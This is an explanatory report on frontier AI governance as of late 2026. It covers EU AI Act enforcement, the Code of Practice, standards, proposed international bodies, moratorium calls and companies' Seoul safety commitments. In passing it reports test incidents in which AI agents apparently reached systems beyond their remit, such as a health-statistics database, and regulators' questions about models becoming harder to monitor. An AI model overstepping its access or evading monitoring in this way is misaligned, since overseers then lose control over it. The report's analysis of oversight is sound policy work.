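The European Union can set legal conditions on every model sold to its roughly 450 million people, whereas a developing country can bargain over which models to buy. Since August 2026, the EU has also been able to fine developers that ignore those conditions. Supporters of binding law argue that companies follow rules more reliably when breaking them is expensive, and that a government with a large market can bind companies without waiting for the United States or China to act.

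Supporters of binding law also expect the rules to spread. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how this "Brussels effect" worked with the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. The fines were large enough to worry company boards, and many multinationals found it more efficient to follow GDPR-style standards everywhere than to manage separate privacy rules in different countries.

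Frontier developers have a similar incentive because training a separate European model would be very expensive. A safeguard built into the shared model also protects users in Brazil. The incentive is weaker for anything that costs little to vary by country. For example, a company can send a safety report only to EU regulators, or launch in Europe last.

### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

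The EU originally meant to regulate only the uses of AI, but lawmakers added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each developer must document how it built the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

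Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40%. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group.

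The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models worried that the threshold would soon cover too many of them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 developers, but estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or take capabilities into account.

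CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model to find systemic risks.
- They must assess those risks and reduce them.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

Under these rules, a developer assesses its own model and can release it without a licence or waiting for approval, much as it can in Britain. Europe differs from Britain in what the authorities can do if they think the developer has judged badly.

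### What applies in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date, if delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; labels for chatbots and deepfakes | |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 |
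| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The delays come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July. The omnibus explains that late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states had made compliance harder than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. But the omnibus did not change the start dates of the rules for frontier models.

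The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it and order the developer to fix a problem, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. The British institute has none of these powers. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It did so three months before the Paris Call committed governments to offer one.

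Regulators need enough staff to use strong powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that, days before enforcement began, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people. The experts who led the drafting had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. They cited Britain's institute as the model because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates and sends people to California to recruit them.

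The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It later asked for more detail, including whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

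The outcome of the investigations could depend on an exemption for research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing. If a company already sells the model in Europe, the Commission can argue that the company must manage risks throughout the model's life, including in internal tests. If the company has never released the model, the exemption is a much stronger defence. A ruling for the companies would mean that the Act does not cover incidents like July's.

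### How the Code of Practice works

The Act describes the four duties in a few lines, and a developer could reasonably ask how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, answers with procedures. Under its safety chapter, a developer preparing a new frontier model would go through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that divides each major risk into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.
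2. During training it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, for example whenever the computing power used reaches a certain amount.
3. Before release it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.
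5. After release it keeps watching for trouble. It must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Each company still sets its own limits, as under the Seoul commitments, but it must now justify them to a regulator that can examine the model and impose a fine. The regulator still depends heavily on what the company tells it. Uuk wrote that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

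The July attack on Hugging Face was an embarrassing early case. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list.

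Companies that refuse to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the law, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). This incentive helps to explain why the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

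### How a technical standard gains legal force

The EU normally leaves technical details to standards, which remain voluntary but can acquire legal weight in five steps:

1. The Commission formally asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on a particular legal requirement and sets a deadline.
2. A joint committee of experts, many of them from industry, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
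4. The Commission checks that the text meets its request and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".
5. A company that follows the listed standard gains a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

Much of a company's legal protection therefore depends on slow committees that few voters have heard of. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

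The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for high-risk AI, the first standard would arrive in mid-2030. Until then, companies can follow the Code. CSET wrote that following the Code also brings a presumption of conformity, but according to the newer European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards do. A signer has good evidence that it complies, but less legal certainty than a listed standard would give it.

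ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI that includes the American, Chinese and British national bodies. Europe can adopt an international standard as its own, and has done so for basic AI terminology. But an international standard gains legal force under the Act only if it meets the Commission's request and appears in the Official Journal.

The best-known example, ISO/IEC 42001, shows why that can fail. Published in 2023, it describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and companies can be certified for following it. But it is built around the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate European standard for quality management, and a company that sells worldwide may end up following both.

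This route could still connect Britain's work on testing to European law. If governments agreed on a way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, ISO and IEC could publish it as a standard and the Commission could ask for a European version. Signers of the Code may already be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subject. The British Standards Institution remains a member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so British experts can help draft European standards. However, EU law reserves the main decisions on standards the Commission requests for national bodies from the EU and other European Economic Area countries.

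### Whether European rules spread

The most striking figure in favour of a Brussels effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the AI Act in their public disclosures, 47% are based outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). But only 13% of the companies studied had a formal AI governance policy, and 53% of those cited the Act, so the 47% amounts to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to obey the Act anyway, and citing a law doesn't show that a company has changed what it does.

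Changes to products provide better evidence. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act, and that Anthropic plans a tool for detecting watermarks in its models' text. Anyone in the world can read a published summary, so the benefit extends beyond Europe whether or not the company intends it. But these changes concern transparency, and a watermark doesn't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

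It is harder to give the EU credit for safety testing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares a late draft of the Code with leading companies' existing public statements about their practices. The companies had also promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks, more than a year before the Commission published the Code. Much of the influence therefore ran from the companies to the Code. The law may instead contribute by stopping companies from abandoning those practices when competition gets tougher. That would matter a great deal, but it is too early to tell.

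Few governments have copied the Act, though its supporters expected it to become a global model. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable ones. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Since the paper came out, South Korea has brought in its own AI law, which also has extra duties for high-impact uses and very large models.

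A law can influence other governments without being copied. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) considers the Act alongside "experimentalist" governance, in which regulators try out provisional rules and revise them based on experience. On that view, other governments could learn from the AI Office's investigations, including its mistakes.

The law could also delay products or keep them out of Europe. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. The best-known cases so far had other causes. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, mainly because of uncertainty over data protection rules, and Apple delayed its AI features there because of a competition law. Europe's digital rules do delay products, but it isn't yet clear how much the AI Act contributes.

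American pressure could weaken the Act more than any delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the American administration might treat enforcement as an attack on its commercial interests, as it had with European competition rules. American complaints didn't stop the frontier duties from taking effect on time, but the AI Office has not yet fined an American developer under them, so its resolve has not really been tested.

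### Regulating models that Europe doesn't build

McNeil notes that Europe is a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, and critics object that it is making rules for an industry it mostly lacks. It risks getting the technical details wrong, and its companies and hospitals will suffer if developers decide that Europe isn't worth the trouble.

Supporters of the Act usually reply that countries regulate imports all the time. A government doesn't need a car industry to require brakes, and Europeans bear the harm if a foreign model fails. The Act also covers Mistral, a French company, so the burden doesn't fall only on foreigners. Britain's institute has shown that a regulator doesn't have to build frontier models to understand them, though it does have to hire people who can test them.

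This reply works well for fines but less well for bans. If the EU bans an unsafe car, people can buy another. If it banned the model that is best at finding software vulnerabilities, European defenders would lose access to it, while attackers elsewhere might not. Knowing this, the developer might doubt that the Commission would carry out the threat. The Commission also can't force the US government to allow a model's export, and it has little leverage over a developer that publishes an open-weight model and sells nothing in Europe.

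EU leaders seem to accept that their law won't be enough on its own. Uuk wrote that the Commission renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said it was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain is seeking agreement before it legislates, while the Commission will enter the same talks already holding companies' risk reports. The experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to use what it learns from those reports in international forums, as long as it protects trade secrets and security.

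## The case for a new international institution

The European Commission can fine frontier developers, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has asked for oversight that reaches beyond Europe. On 21 September 2026 she signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, had launched. The signers want governments to consider a permanent international body for frontier AI. Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed such bodies with very different powers.

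### The Call for Control

The signers addressed each of their three demands to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted tests.
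- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand is stricter than anything in the Paris Call, but only governments can make a test mandatory for all companies, and the signers didn't promise to pass the necessary laws. The third demand is loose because governments need only "explore" an institution, which they could do by sending a diplomat to a few meetings.

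If the institution existed and testers found that a new model could design a dangerous pathogen without expert help, the institution would summon governments to discuss it. The Call gives the institution no power to stop the model's release, so the outcome would depend mainly on the developer's home government.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries, counting von der Leyen, had joined at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries, probably because both Finland's president and its prime minister had signed.

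Britain, the United States, China, Japan, India and France were absent from the first list, though France seems to have joined by 24 September. The President of Finland has kept the statement open to other leaders.

None of the 20 original countries is home to a company at the forefront of AI. The group still has some leverage because the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the signers didn't threaten to use that leverage.

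Five of the first six states to sign the Paris Call had already joined the Call for Control, but Germany, Australia and most of the other states that had joined it did not sign in Paris, at least at first. One possible reason is that the Call for Control mostly asks others to act, whereas the Paris Call contains commitments by its signers.

Britain has since strengthened its ties with Norway on AI, but has not moved towards supporting the Call. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. The statement creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention the Call or a new institution.

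### What a separate body could add

An international body could have the right to examine models without an invitation. The British institute lost access to new American models in September because the White House asked two companies to wait. If the United States had ratified a treaty giving inspectors access, the same request would have broken international law. The United States could still have refused, but refusing would have done it more diplomatic damage.

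A shared body's findings might also be easier to believe. When the American testing centre reports that a Chinese model is unsafe, Beijing can point to the centre's mission to promote American technology. It would find the same result harder to dismiss if Chinese scientists had helped run the test.

The most important argument concerns trust between rivals. In a hypothetical example, two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 units of benefit, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that slows down alone gets nothing, while its rival gets 2.

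Each country wants to slow down only if the other does. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. An institution that raised each country's estimate of *p* from 40% to 60%, by reporting honestly on what the other was doing, would lead both to slow down without punishing anyone.

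But the result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. If it gets 4 units instead of 2, it expects 1 + 3*p* from racing, which is always more than the 3*p* it expects from cooperating. Good information is then no longer enough, and the institution would need to impose penalties or offer rewards. Someone who thinks that the leader in AI will dominate the century will expect the larger gain, while someone who thinks that an uncontrolled model would harm its owner as much as anyone will probably expect the smaller one. Much of the disagreement over what a new institution could achieve comes from this difference.

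### What the existing treaty covers

Supporters of a new body can also point to the narrow scope of existing law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty that sets general rules for AI. China's WAICO agreement is also a treaty, but it sets up an organisation. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

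States that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must have ways to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. These are serious duties for a government that uses AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, but they don't require a state to examine frontier models or test whether they could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

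Several exemptions make the gap wider:

- The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state can choose between applying the treaty's duties and taking "other appropriate measures".
- It excludes national defence altogether, in addition to letting states exempt national security activities.
- It excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

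The exception for testing might cover some of the summer's incidents. An agent that gets into a database of health statistics during a test could violate people's privacy, so a state that had applied the treaty to private companies could argue that the treaty required it to act. Even then, no international inspector would visit the developer, because the treaty relies on each state's own supervisors and on reports that states send to a conference of the treaty's members.

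### Four designs

Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compared possible bodies by the jobs they would do. They gave standards and monitoring to one organisation and added another to spread access to the technology. The table lists standards and inspection separately because they require governments to give up different things.

| Design | Closest existing body | Main job | What governments would have to accept |
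|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assess the evidence | Unwelcome findings |
| Standards and certification body | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Write minimum rules and check that states enforce them | Audits of their regulators |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check developers and data centres directly | Foreign inspectors on their territory |
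| Joint research project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Study or build advanced models together | Shared costs and shared secrets |

The scientific body would be the easiest to create but the least necessary, because the UN's Scientific Panel already does most of what it would do. But the Panel has no right to see companies' unpublished test results. Governments could help the Panel more by getting it access to those results than by founding a second panel.

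#### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a certification body in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They call their approach "jurisdictional certification", because the body would certify states and leave the supervision of companies to them. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, for instance that developers of the most capable models need a licence.
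2. Each state writes these standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The international body checks the law and the enforcement, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling them specialised chips.

The trade penalty gives a reluctant government a reason to join, and companies don't have to reveal their secrets to foreign officials. Each government also keeps some freedom over how it regulates, which might make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept.

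ICAO similarly audits governments' oversight of aviation and leaves national regulators to oversee the airlines. The strongest penalties come from countries with large markets. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico had fixed the problems.

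This worked because Mexico needed the American market. With frontier AI, it is mostly other countries that depend on the United States. If the United States failed its audit, the other members would probably be unwilling to give up the best models and the many products made with their help. One careless American company could also cause every other American company to lose its certificate, and the body might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty.

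Aviation also differs from AI in that a country can keep out an aircraft it considers unsafe. Regulators around the world had relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed within five months. China grounded the plane in March 2019, and many other countries closed their airspace to it before the American regulator acted. Relying on one country's tests had failed, but other countries could still protect themselves because an aircraft needs somewhere to land. A government has no comparable way to keep out an open-weight model that anyone can download, or a cyberattack by an agent running abroad.

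A frontier AI body would have far fewer developers to deal with than ICAO has airlines, so it could inspect them directly. The better reason to certify states is that governments are more likely to agree to it.

#### Inspecting developers directly

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. They described an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies release their models.

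The nuclear comparison holds in some respects. Like AI, nuclear technology has peaceful uses that many countries want, and the agency was founded to help states with those uses in exchange for checks that they are not building weapons. An AI agency could offer computing power and training in return for inspections, which would suit the countries that met in Barbados. Both technologies also depend on expensive equipment that only a few suppliers make.

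The comparison is much weaker for what inspectors would count. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so its inspectors can weigh material and look for losses. A stolen model might leave no loss to find, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. AI inspectors could count chips, but that wouldn't tell them whether a model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors have missed things too. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting.

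Membership is an even harder problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency on that model would inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly but let America and China, whose companies build nearly all the models that worry people, choose what to open. It would therefore need stronger inspection powers over those two countries than the IAEA has over the nuclear powers.

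The IAEA also took more than three years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI could match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*). If he is right, an agency created at the same speed would arrive too late to help with the first such systems.

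#### Doing the research together

Governments could also pool money and scientists, as European countries did when they founded CERN in 1954. Ho and colleagues described a modest version, a joint project that would work only on safety and get access to powerful models and computers. Its results could help every developer, and a government could join without accepting any rules.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a far more ambitious version, in which members would ban anyone in the world outside the consortium from building advanced AI. This would end the race between companies, but no outside competitor would be left to expose a mistake or an abuse of power inside the consortium. The consortium would also have to persuade the leading companies' home governments to close down their most valuable businesses.

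CERN is a better model for the modest version. Its members share discoveries in particle physics that have no direct military or commercial use, and its yearly budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI infrastructure. A joint AI project with a budget that size could do useful safety research, but it could not build a model to rival the leading ones.

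### A board without a treaty

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has suggested a technology stability body. The obvious model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in London in April 2009, after the financial crisis, and its members include central banks, regulators and finance ministries from both the United States and China.

The Financial Stability Board was not created by a treaty, and its decisions aren't legally binding. Its members agree on standards, apply them under their own laws and review each other's progress. Every year the board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. A similar body for AI could list the developers that need the closest supervision and leave governments to supervise them.

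An international board of AI officials could start within months, and a government that rejects "global governance" could join without giving up any authority. But the equivalent body for banking works partly because its members could already give orders to banks. The EU has similar powers over frontier AI developers, while Britain, for example, has yet to pass a frontier AI law. If its members couldn't give orders to developers at home, the board would mostly exchange information.

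The companies have been asking for such an institution. ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* describes a private lunch at the G7 summit in June where Altman proposed a formal international forum. It would establish accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI can do and give governments a place to cooperate. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Altman's forum would be much weaker than the authority he and his colleagues described in 2023, since it apparently could not inspect a company or restrict a release.

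At the same lunch, Amodei asked for cooperation on access to frontier models, responses to cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and a chip trade framework that would exclude China. Hallas (2026) wrote in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the Call for Control echoed a global body that Anthropic had proposed.

### What the companies asked of the Security Council

Altman asked the Security Council on 23 September for common standards, secure channels and "accurate and speedy" incident reports, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). These requests don't require a new institution, because existing organisations could write the standards, run the channels and collect the reports. Clément Delangue's proposal that developers share full records of what their agents did would need more authority, because a company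 that has just caused an accident has good reasons to keep its records private.

Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Almost every government could accept this, partly because it would change so little. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans these weapons however they are made, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires states to outlaw them for terrorists too. A new agreement would be more useful if it required developers to test their models for this danger and maintain safeguards, or added the inspections the Convention lacks.

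He was asking for agreements that China could join, three months after proposing a chip trade that excluded it. Governments can pursue both at once, as Western countries did in the Cold War when they restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. But China may ask for access to chips as a condition of any agreement.

The companies' motives deserve some suspicion, since international standards could spare them dozens of national ones, and a slow negotiation would leave them free in the meantime. ABC News noted that both had released new models in the week or so after their leaders called for the industry to slow down. Altman told the Council that OpenAI was not in a race that prevented it from slowing down. If that is true of every company, the case for a body to coordinate a slowdown is weaker, but the Council had only the companies' own statements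 to rely on.

### The call for a moratorium

Some campaigners think all these designs are too slow or too mild. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

In an earlier, more modest appeal in September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact them. With less than a month left before that deadline, governments have not agreed on any.

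The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes a position between the two. Its president responded to the September meetings in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). He welcomed the calls for cooperation but wanted every country to act immediately. He asked for licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

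Governments could start on most of this list without waiting for an institution. The halt would be harder to define, because engineers at the leading companies already use AI to write much of their code. A rule would have to set a limit on AI's share of the work on a new model, and someone would have to check that companies kept to it.

A full moratorium would be simpler to state, and it would give governments time to build the necessary institutions. It would also hold back useful models, including those that find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Unless the moratorium also covered chips, companies could keep buying them during the pause and train much larger models as soon as it ended.

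A moratorium can begin without a treaty, but it may not last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The three countries signed a treaty in 1963, but it allowed underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them.

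## Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

Britain's approach depends on AI companies keeping promises that no court can enforce. The European Union wrote a law because it expected some companies to break such promises, and most plans for a new international institution are based on the same concern. Since 2023, companies have kept their promises to publish documents fairly often. They have a worse record on promises to stop work or give governments early access, which require greater sacrifices.

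### Who published a safety framework

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more signed later. The UK government last updated the list of signers in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

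Twelve of the 20 signers had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The twelve include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

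The deadline seems to have mattered to the companies that did publish. More than half of the 12 frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Meta, G42 and Microsoft published theirs in the week before the summit, and Amazon published on the summit's opening day. xAI released a draft that month and a finished version in August.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework by late 2025. But neither had the French company Mistral or the American company Inflection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still hadn't published one by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

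### What the frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul text (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024) contains eight numbered promises. The table compares them with the companies' record. Most of the counts are METR's. The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which checked the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The last two rows draw on the Future of Life Institute's index.

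| Promise | Record |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Nine of 12 frameworks specify when or how often to test |
| 2. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nine name capabilities that would trigger action; every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| 3. Explain which safeguards would keep risk below the thresholds | All 12 describe safeguards for released models and 11 cover theft; plans for loss of control are mostly ideas for research |
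| 4. Don't develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development |
| 5. Keep improving the methods | All 12 say how they will update the framework |
| 6. Assign roles and resources | All 12 mention some form of oversight; seven scored zero on internal audit |
| 7. Publish how they are carrying this out, and tell governments more in private | Anthropic and Meta reported that most of their framework was in operation; Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were still putting theirs into practice |
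| 8. Explain what part outsiders play | Reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests |

All 20 signers promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain, but only eight published conditions for stopping development.

The overall scores in Stelling and colleagues range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is harsh for a young industry, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their methods. The scores are also based on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting existing practices.

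The wording is a more serious problem than the low scores. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but many frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Suppose a company promises to stop if its model gives "significant" help to people making a weapon. If tests show that the model helps, the company can decide that the help was moderate, and outsiders can't prove that it broke its promise.

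### Promises to stop

OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment its policy had implied since 2023, that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

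Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defend the change with reservations. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, and that the company has kept its existing safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant costly safeguards or a pause. They would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

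The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons. But the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has no exception for competition, so a company that goes ahead because a rival has weaker safeguards is relying on an exception it created itself.

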